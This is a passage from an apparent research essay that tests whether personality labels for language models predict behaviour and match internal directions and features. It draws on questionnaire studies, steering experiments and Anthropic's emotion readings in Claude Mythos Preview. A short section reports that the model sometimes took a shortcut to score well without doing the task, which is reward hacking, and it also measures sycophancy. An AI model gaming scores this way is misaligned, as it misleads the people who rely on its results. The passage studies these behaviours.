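| Warmth, experts | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.60 | | |
| Caution, choices | **0.15** | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.00 | |
| Warmth, choices | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.60 |

Campbell and Fiske wanted the bold correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits. Here the bold correlations are much lower than those between different traits measured by the same method. A model's self-reported caution predicts its self-reported warmth far better than it predicts how cautious its choices are.

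We can divide the variance of each score as we did for the experts' ratings, with a method effect in place of shared rater bias. Two methods that measure caution share only the trait, so the correlation between their scores, 0.15, is the proportion of variance due to the trait. Caution and warmth scores from one questionnaire share only the method, so their correlation, 0.60, is the proportion due to the method, four times as much as the trait. The remaining 0.25 is error.

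Researchers who used only the questionnaire could easily miss this. Two sets of questions about caution would correlate at 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, which looks respectable, and the researchers might take the 0.60 correlation between caution and warmth as evidence of a broad trait of good character. Adding questions would not remove the method effect, just as adding experts does not remove a bias they all share. Averaging one score from each of the three methods would help because the method effects partly cancel out. The average would correlate with the trait at 0.59, compared with 0.39 for a single score.

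In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in eight open models. They gave each model a long and a short questionnaire on values, and a long and a short one on the Big Five. To measure behaviour, they took 104 real queries, each with five ready-made responses, and calculated how likely the model was to produce each response. An earlier study with 681 people had linked the responses to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues then ranked each model's values and traits by each method.

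| | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones, so their rankings should agree. The correlations also compare the order of traits within a model, whereas Campbell and Fiske's table compares respondents on each trait, and a ranking of only five traits is a rough measure. But the result is harder to dismiss because the people who rated the responses had also filled in the short questionnaires. Their scores predicted which responses they found close to their own thinking, so the questionnaires and the responses are related in people.

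The wording of the questions may explain part of the method effect. Questionnaire items often make it obvious which trait they measure, and a model that recognises the trait can give matching answers. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

### Self-reported traits and behaviour in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether self-reported traits predict behaviour. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They then measured five kinds of behaviour:

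- **Risk-taking:** how many of 32 face-down cards the model turns over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Stereotyping:** whether it assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" unevenly to two social groups.
- **Overconfidence:** how far its confidence in factual answers exceeds its accuracy.
- **Inconsistency:** how much its confidence changes when it sees its answer again.
- **Sycophancy:** whether it reverses a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma after the user takes the other side.

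For most pairs of trait and behaviour, research on people suggested whether the relationship should be positive or negative. For instance, extraverted people take more risks, and agreeable people conform more. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, varying the system prompt and temperature, and checked whether its self-reported traits were related to its behaviour as they are in people.

About 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, more than chance alone would produce. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50 percent. Across all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance, at 82 percent.

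Human studies compare different people, whereas this analysis compares runs of the same model. A model's trait scores usually vary little from run to run, and Han and colleagues found that post-training makes most of them vary even less. Predicting behaviour from such small differences is hard, and failing to do so is weak evidence about whether high-scoring models behave differently from low-scoring ones.

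Han and colleagues' second experiment largely avoids this problem because it produced large differences in the scores. When they prompted the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little or inconsistently. When they prompted the models to be self-regulated, self-reported self-regulation rose, but the number of cards the models turned over did not reliably change. The self-regulation prompt also lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, so it did not isolate the trait it named.

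Prompted characters can still affect what models write, as Serapio-García and colleagues reported. An agreeable character may well use noticeably warmer words. Han and colleagues' tasks required a single number or a "yes" or "no", so the answers could not vary in tone. A character prompt may therefore support a descriptive claim about a model's style but not a dispositional claim about its decisions.

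### Choices in four settings

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its questionnaires and behavioural tests on the same material. The researchers chose 20 patterns of behaviour from five established instruments, such as keeping things organised, taking financial risks and acting rashly when upset. For each pattern they used 160 scenarios, 3,200 in all, each with two sensible options. In one, six bags of groceries lie mixed up in the kitchen, and the model can leave everything in the bags or put it away in order. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them.

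The scenarios came in four settings. The model either said what it would do itself, advised a user on an everyday matter, recommended a way to handle a task, or carried out the task. A model's profile was the percentage of its choices that followed each pattern. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original 137 questionnaire items and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

On average, the questionnaire score and the percentage of choices were 22.7 points apart. The gap was at least 40 points for a fifth of the combinations of model and pattern. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported more strongly than they showed in their choices.

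A model's answers and choices can be consistent even when there is a gap between their scores. Suppose a model "agrees a little" with every statement about being tidy, which converts to 75. If it has a mild but steady preference for tidiness, it will pick the tidy option every time and score 100 on choices, a gap of 25 points. So the 22.7-point gap shows that we can't read a model's rate of choices off its questionnaire score. It doesn't show whether models with higher questionnaire scores make the matching choice more often.

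The choices were very consistent within each setting. When Liu and colleagues randomly divided each pattern's 40 scenarios in one setting into two halves, the profiles from the two halves correlated at 0.933 on average. Profiles from different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice settings were the most alike, at 0.89. For a typical pattern, a model's percentages in its highest and lowest settings differed by 23.4 points.

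A profile can be this reliable and still depend on the setting, because each random half contains scenarios from only one setting. For example, a model might pick the organised option 80 percent of the time when it speaks on its own behalf and 30 percent of the time when it carries out tasks. Any large half of the scenarios from the first setting will give about 80 percent, and any large half from the second will give about 30 percent. The measurement is reliable within each setting, but the average of 55 percent doesn't describe the model's behaviour in either one.

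Some of the consistency may also come from traits that assistants share. If nearly all of them choose fair dealing over cheating, any two profiles will correlate, even profiles from different models. To find out how much of a profile is specific to one model, researchers would have to measure how much more that model's profiles from two settings resemble each other than they resemble other models' profiles.

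The dependence on setting makes it hard to name a single dominant mode. Suppose the therapists' chatbot gives Adult responses to 80 percent of technical questions and 35 percent of requests for personal advice, and Parent responses to the rest. If three-quarters of the transcripts are technical, 69 percent of the responses are Adult. If only a quarter are technical, 46 percent are Adult, and the dominant mode is Parent. The therapists could label every response correctly in both samples and still name a different dominant mode for each.

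Researchers should report the modes for each setting separately. "Adult with technical questions, Parent with personal ones" is less memorable than "Adult", but it predicts behaviour better. If researchers need one overall figure, they can weight each setting by how often it occurs in actual use.

### Stated preferences and advice

Stated preferences among tasks are easier to check than broad traits, because researchers can offer the model the same tasks and see what it picks. Eleos AI Research did this alongside its interviews with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's published summary, the model's stated preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

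Leaving out harmful tasks makes prediction harder. A model that says it dislikes harmful tasks and also avoids them would raise the correlation, even if its stated preferences among ordinary tasks didn't predict its behaviour. The summary gives no correlation, so we can't compare the result with other studies. The format of the question can also affect the preferences a model reports. The LessWrong post *do llms have stable preferences* found that models' ratings of tasks were not consistent between free-form and structured answers.

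One of the preferences in Eleos's study did predict behaviour. A version of Mythos Preview named "corporate positivity-speak" as something it would write only reluctantly. The model wrote it without protest when a user asked. But when Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones. An instruction can hide a preference because the model follows it whatever its preference, so a test of preferences has to let the model refuse without any loss to the user.

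Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) compared models' dispositions with people's in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*. They turned questionnaire statements into realistic scenarios with two courses of action, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and another model decided which action the advice supported. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 said which action they preferred.

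When all ten people agreed, the largest models nearly always recommended the same action. When agreement was high but below 90 percent, they chose the majority's action in roughly 80 to 85 percent of scenarios. In some recurring exceptions, models encouraged people to show their emotions at work where the human participants preferred composure. The models also often favoured harmony in disputes where participants would have held their position.

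Scenarios on which everyone agrees are useful for checking a model's judgement, but they are poor tests of personality because they leave little room for individual differences. Scenarios on which people disagreed are more revealing. The models still answered these confidently, and different models leaned in different directions.

Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this confidence as a shortcoming because the models did not reflect the range of human opinion. That criticism is fair if a model is supposed to represent a population, but if we treat it as one individual, we should expect steady answers, since a person who prefers to stand their ground will probably say so each time we ask.

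Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' advice with their self-reports. Models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness, but their advice leaned towards acting immediately. However, a model that gives impulsive advice may still be careful when it carries out a task itself. The human answers have a similar limit, because someone who prefers composure at work may not manage it during an argument.

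### Do questionnaires predict behaviour any better in people?

Defenders of personality questionnaires can reply that this standard is unfair to models, because trait scores also predict single acts badly in people. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) made this point and led to decades of argument among psychologists about whether behaviour depends more on the person or on the situation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the book when stating that correlations between traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. The invented correlation of 0.15 between self-report and choice would therefore be unremarkable in people.

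The usual answer in defence of traits is that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour. A conscientious person may miss one deadline because a train was late, but over a year the late trains matter less. If a trait correlates at r₁ with one act, and acts correlate with one another at r̄ on average, its correlation with the average of k acts is:

rₖ = r₁√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r̄)

If a questionnaire score correlates 0.20 with a single act (r₁) and the acts correlate 0.10 with one another on average (r̄), the score correlates 0.46 with the average of ten acts and 0.58 with the average of fifty. A questionnaire can therefore be quite good at predicting what someone usually does even if it is nearly useless for predicting what they will do on one occasion.

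This is a good objection to parts of *The Personality Illusion*, such as the card game, where each run produced one decision. It is weaker against Liu and colleagues, whose profiles average 160 choices for each pattern and are highly reliable.

Weak human-like links also don't explain why only about half of the significant links in Han and colleagues' study ran in the human direction. If the true correlation in people is 0.20, few random groups of 27 people will give a significant result, but about 99 percent of the significant results will have the right sign. If the true correlation is only 0.10, about 91 percent will. The comparison is rough because 27 runs of a model are not like 27 people, but weak human-like links should have matched the human direction far more than 52 percent of the time.

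Broad traits may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind the earlier study, asked about specific intentions, such as whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers tested 11 models, sometimes asking the questions in the same conversation as the task and sometimes in a separate one.

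| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the model answered the more specific questions and did the behavioural tasks in the same conversation, the average correlation between its answers and its behaviour was 0.25, or 0.40 without implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected implicit bias to be an exception, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. For the other three behaviours, the best Big Five traits had correlations of at most 0.07. The more specific questions therefore predicted behaviour much better, at least when the model could still see its answers.

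That condition matters because a model can match its behaviour to answers it has just given. When the questions were in a separate conversation, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The questions also seem to have changed how sycophantic the models were, since a model's sycophancy with the questions in view had practically no correlation (−0.02) with its sycophancy without them. Chatbot users will rarely have the model's questionnaire answers in their conversation, so the results from separate conversations are the ones to rely on.

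These correlations again compare runs of the same model, 54 for each in the main experiment, so even a figure that matches the human 0.47 is not comparable to it. A fair comparison would correlate the self-reports of many different models with each model's average behaviour over many acts, put the same questions and situations to people, and keep self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. It would also need far more than a dozen models, because with 12, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.75, even if the models are unrelated. Google's study comes closest, with 25 models and human answers to the same scenarios.

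These studies mainly test what models say about themselves, so they don't show how well an expert panel's label would predict behaviour. Experts' ratings may well be more accurate than self-reports, because experts judge text a model wrote for users, which is closer to the behaviour they want to predict. Researchers could have a panel rate how Adult several dozen models are in ordinary conversations, then count how often each model asks for missing facts and how often it scolds in new conversations with angry users. The ratings should predict these counts better than they predict something irrelevant, such as response length. They should also predict the counts more accurately than a simple tally of questions and scolding in the transcripts the panel read.

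## Testing whether the label matches something inside the model

If a panel's ratings predict how often a chatbot scolds angry users, they support a dispositional claim. The explanatory claim also requires something inside the chatbot that functions as the Adult ego state and, on the causal account of validity, produces the differences in the ratings. Post-training might instead have rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and separately penalised it for scolding.

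Researchers who have a model's weights can test a claim like this more directly than psychologists usually can in people. They can read the numbers that the model computes during a conversation, change some of them, and run the same conversation again with everything else held fixed. Psychologists can rarely test such a claim directly, because they can't rerun a client's argument with one thing changed in the client's brain. Outside researchers can run these tests themselves only on models whose developers publish the weights, so for a proprietary chatbot they depend on the developer.

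### Finding and using a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers. To look for an "Adult" direction, researchers would:

1. write pairs of responses to the same situations, one Adult and one Parent;
2. run every response through the model and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the response's tokens;
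3. average the activations over all the Adult responses, and separately over all the Parent responses;
4. subtract the Parent average from the Adult average, and divide the result by its length.

Suppose a toy model has three activations per layer. The Adult average is (5, 2, 6) and the Parent average is (2, 2, 2). The difference is (3, 0, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).

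Researchers can use the direction to read a new response. If its activations are (4, 1, 5), they multiply the matching numbers and add them up, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The Adult average scores 7.8 on this measure and the Parent average 2.8, so the new response is closer to the Adult. They can also use the direction to steer, by adding a multiple of it while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + c × direction

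With c = 2, the activations become (5.2, 1, 6.6). A negative c pushes the model towards the Parent.

The two responses in a pair concern the same situation, so subtracting one from the other should mostly remove the situation's effect. Any other consistent difference between the Parent and Adult responses remains. If the Parent responses are all shorter, the direction will partly represent length, much as a panel's agreement can partly reflect calm prose.

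### Steering the reason as well as the choice

Liu and colleagues, who found that behavioural profiles changed with the setting, also looked for directions inside the model that correspond to their 20 patterns of behaviour. For each pattern, they built one direction from written rationales that state why the behaviour is attractive and another from final responses. They built each direction from 40 pairs of generated texts and tested it on new scenarios. They call the first kind "thought-derived", but they had the rationales written for this purpose, so these don't record the model's own reasoning.

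Steering with the directions from rationales had large effects. Averaged over seven open models and all 20 patterns, the models chose the option a direction favoured 21 percent of the time without steering, 83 percent when steered towards it and 10 percent when steered away from it. Directions taken from first-person scenarios also worked when the model gave advice or carried out a task, though somewhat less well.

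The two kinds of direction could produce the same choice but different explanations. In the scenario with six bags of mixed groceries, Llama 3.1 8B normally chooses to put everything away in order. With either direction added, it chose to leave the groceries in the bags. With the direction from rationales, the stated reason was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible. The reasons given with the direction from responses were that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack and that searching the bags later was no big deal. The pattern was supposed to be a preference for improvising, but the second explanation is dismissive, a change Liu and colleagues call trait drift.

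In another scenario, both directions made the model stop after organising four shelves, but its reasons differed. With the first, it wrote that the rest was too tedious for the benefit, which is the lack of perseverance that Liu and colleagues wanted. With the second, it wrote that it was no perfectionist and that other people could tolerate the result. Counting only the model's choices would not have distinguished the two directions here.

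Liu and colleagues illustrate drift with examples from five patterns, which don't show how often it happens. The comparison also favours the direction built from rationales, which are texts that explain choices. The steered models were explaining their choices too, so that direction should produce explanations that match the intended motive better. Still, the finding is a useful warning to anyone who wants to steer a chatbot towards the Adult, because a direction built from Adult responses might stop the chatbot from scolding by making it indifferent to the user.

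Liu and colleagues checked whether the effects were specific by steering Llama with other directions of the same strength. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the model's choices when they steered it one way and when they steered it the other.

| Direction added | Average gap in choices |
|---|---|
| The pattern's own direction | 77.9 |
| The most similar direction from another pattern | 63.0 |
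| A direction of middling similarity | 28.0 |
| The least similar direction | 42.8 |
| A random direction | 9.1 |

The random directions had little effect, so the result doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But a direction for an unrelated pattern still moved choices by more than half as much as the direction for the intended pattern. For example, when steered towards sensation seeking, the model chose to leave its recipes scattered because hunting for them would be exciting. Changing the expected choice is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the expected trait.

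Researchers can also compare the directions with each other using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In people, being organised and being productive are both parts of conscientiousness, but their directions in Llama had a similarity of 0.03. The directions for the five kinds of risk-taking were more similar to each other, at 0.44 to 0.87. So in this model, "takes risks" might describe something with a common internal basis, while "conscientious" looks more like a name for several separate things. These results come from one small model, and separate directions could still lead to behaviours that occur together.

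### Features, and what psychologists' agreement adds

Researchers can also look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Liu and colleagues trained one with 131,072 features that uses 64 at a time. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately with few features, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is most active to decide what to call it. That name is also a reader's label, so it needs checking like any other.

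In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for features linked to the Big Five traits in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences describing how a high scorer and a low scorer would react to the same situation. They selected features that were active much more often for one kind of sentence, then steered the model with each feature at several strengths and looked at its answers to open-ended questions.

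Many features that tracked a trait in text had no effect on what the model wrote. One was active in 88 percent of the conscientious sentences and 10 percent of the others, but steering the model with it produced nearly the same answer, about remaining calm and focused, at every strength.

Three psychologists independently judged whether each of 723 candidate features changed the trait. Before they discussed their disagreements, their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.74. After discussion, they accepted 138 features, about one in five. A language model given the same task accepted 286, including 183 that the psychologists had rejected. Zhang and colleagues then chose one feature per trait and tested it on a multiple-choice personality test made for language models. Scores are the share of answers that express the trait.

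| Trait | Psychologists' kappa | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Extraversion | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Openness | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

These kappas mean more than the same values would for a panel that names a chatbot's trait. The psychologists compared one model's answers to one question, and the answers differed only in the strength of a single feature. If the psychologists tend to rate calm prose as conscientious, this bias affects all the answers about equally and largely cancels out when they compare them. Their agreement therefore supports the causal claim that turning this feature up makes the text read as more agreeable.

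Raters may still share some bias, because steering can change the model's style along with the trait. Turning up one extraversion feature made the model's answers livelier and added exclamation marks. Psychologists who treat exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion would all accept that feature, whether or not the model had become more sociable. Raters may also see a change because they expect one. The language-model judge received the trait's name and the steering strength with each answer. A stricter test would hide both, mix in random features, and ask the psychologists which trait, if any, had changed.

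The feature chosen for conscientiousness shows how hard it can be to say what a feature represents. About 86 percent of its strongest activations were on full stops, but its activity also varied with the content of the sentence. In a reworded set of sentences, it was active in 349 of the 500 conscientious ones and only 20 of the 500 others. Zhang and colleagues think models gather up the meaning of a sentence at its end, which is plausible. If so, the feature could represent conscientiousness, or something broader that the conscientious sentences shared, such as good behaviour.

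Zhang and colleagues also report that steering changed the model's social skills in ways that fit research on people, which they call "functional faithfulness". The results are mixed. Steering towards conscientiousness raised the score for ethical competence from 0.46 to 0.62, as one might expect. Agreeableness was supposed to improve anger management and ethical competence, but steering towards it left both scores unchanged. The apparent benefit for anger management comes from steering away from agreeableness, which lowered that score from 0.52 to 0.29. Steering towards neuroticism raised the score for social warmth. They attribute this to more emotional writing, but a fall would have been just as easy to explain.

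### Emotion directions in Claude Mythos Preview

To look for emotions inside Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the model process invented stories whose characters feel a named emotion, and derived a direction for each emotion from the activations. It says these directions pick up "functional emotions", meaning internal representations of emotion concepts that influence behaviour. Anthropic reports that steering the model with an emotion's direction shifts its preferences and behaviour in ways that fit that emotion.

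In one test, the model had to answer a simple question using a faulty command-line tool that never returned any output. It tried 847 times. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The reading for "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing the output into file names. Near the end, the reading for "sorry" rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

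This may reflect the content of the transcript rather than the model's mood. The model was also writing comments in its code such as "# This is getting desperate", so the transcript had become a text about someone running out of options. A direction that represents the idea of desperation should respond to such a text. Anthropic itself notes that the directions respond to the emotions of any character in the context, including the user and fictional people, and that they mostly reflect the current passage rather than a lasting state.

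Researchers could give the model a log of another programmer's 847 failed attempts and ask it to summarise them. If activation along the "desperate" direction rises as much as it did in the original task, the reading reflects the events described and is weak evidence about the model's own situation. Researchers could also rerun the original task while suppressing that direction. If the model then gave up sooner, or stopped trying odd workarounds, the direction would have been contributing to its behaviour.

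Anthropic describes a second, more suggestive case, in which the model was asked to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The reading for "desperate" rose as the model kept failing, fell when the model decided to prove only a trivial special case, and jumped when the model doubted that even this would work. In some other transcripts, such readings rose before the model used a shortcut to get a good score without doing the task. We would expect that order if the representation contributes to the behaviour, but repeated failures could also cause both the rise and the shortcut.

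These directions are also relevant to the psychiatrist's prediction that Mythos Preview would suppress distress in order to perform. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and compared the internal readings with another model's ratings of how much emotion the answers expressed. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was. In some answers the readings were clearly more negative than the text, as they would be if the model were suppressing distress. But in most of these answers, the model described an emotion without expressing it. In one, it wrote of "something that functions like resistance. Not distress exactly". The other model rated the distress in that answer as low, while the internal reading for depression was far above average. Discussing distress in order to deny it could easily produce that result even if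 the model had no distress to suppress.

### Do related behaviours change together?

If a construct is the common cause of several behaviours, changing it should change all of them, including ones nobody worked on directly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

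Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on short, immediate thoughts about everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 343 of these reactions, all written from one of six beliefs: worthless, unlovable, incapable, or their opposites. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine other clinicians, who hadn't seen the key, matched the replies to the beliefs with a kappa of 0.62 and were right 80 percent of the time.

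Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 17 percent of the time on average, which is the chance rate. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often in the five areas that the training had not covered, such as coping and memory. Training on neutral reactions did not produce this increase, and the increase was still 15 points for the test items least similar to the training text. A general shift in tone can't explain all of it, because 46 to 52 percent of replies with the trained tone, positive or negative, expressed the trained belief, compared with the 33 percent expected if only the tone had changed. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it increased "worthless" replies even more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

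The change also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues had specified in advance which belief should affect which task. Models trained to sound incapable knew as many facts as those trained to sound capable. But on factual questions that both answered correctly, the models trained to sound incapable gave the option "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability, though only four of their training reactions contained that phrase. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own, while training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of this kind.

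Wu and colleagues also found part of the change inside the models. For each belief, they subtracted the untrained model's activations from the trained model's, using only the 12 questions about immediate thoughts. Adding the resulting direction to the untrained model moved its answers in the other areas towards the same belief. The largest of these shifts were 30 to 60 percent as big as those from training. They also removed the part of the weight changes that was specific to a belief, which made the trained model less likely to choose that belief over others with the same tone. Removing the part for a different belief made almost no difference.

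This is some of the best evidence that a psychological construct can organise a language model's behaviour, because one change affected many behaviours roughly as a theory about people had predicted. It is weaker evidence that the models work as Beck thought people do. In his theory, situations trigger beliefs, so failing an exam should trigger the belief "incapable" more than a quarrel with a friend does. The trained models did not show this pattern. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Much of the effect in the questionnaire was therefore a general preference for a certain kind of reply, regardless of the situation.

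The beliefs were also more distinct in the models than in people. When 515 adults completed a shorter version of the questionnaire, those who chose a negative belief in one area were hardly more likely to choose the same belief in another area than a different negative one. This difference may be because each model had learned only one belief.

None of the ten models had a dominant belief before training, and for six of them, the most frequently chosen belief changed with the instructions. The study therefore shows that developers can install something like a core belief, perhaps by accident when they train a companion chatbot on emotional dialogue. It is not evidence that an ordinary assistant already has one.

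### From steering to an explanation

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but explaining the behaviour requires showing that the direction normally causes it. A handbrake can stop a car, for example, but drivers don't normally use it to stop at traffic lights.

The strength of the steering widens this gap. Liu and colleagues shifted the activations by 1.4 to 4.1 times the average difference between the two opposite ways of acting. Zhang and colleagues set their features to five times the highest level recorded during the autoencoder's training, and to minus five times that level, although such features are normally never negative. The model may never reach such states in ordinary conversation.

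To test the "Adult" explanation, researchers could start with ordinary conversations, without steering the model. The reading on the Adult direction should predict which responses a blinded panel will call Adult, and predict them better than the reading on a direction for calm prose. They could then remove the Adult direction from the activations and rerun the same conversations. If the chatbot starts to scold and stops asking for missing facts, while its grammar and knowledge stay the same, the direction is probably part of what normally causes the Adult behaviour. If only the scolding changes, the label combines two behaviours that have separate causes in the model. If nothing changes, the model either doesn't use the direction or has another way to produce the same behaviour.

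A positive result would justify saying that something in the model performs part of the Adult's function, but it would not show that the model experiences anything. Anthropic does not treat its emotion readings as evidence for or against experience, and Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, without making any claim about experience. The "desperate" direction came from stories about invented characters, and the model can represent their desperation without being desperate itself.
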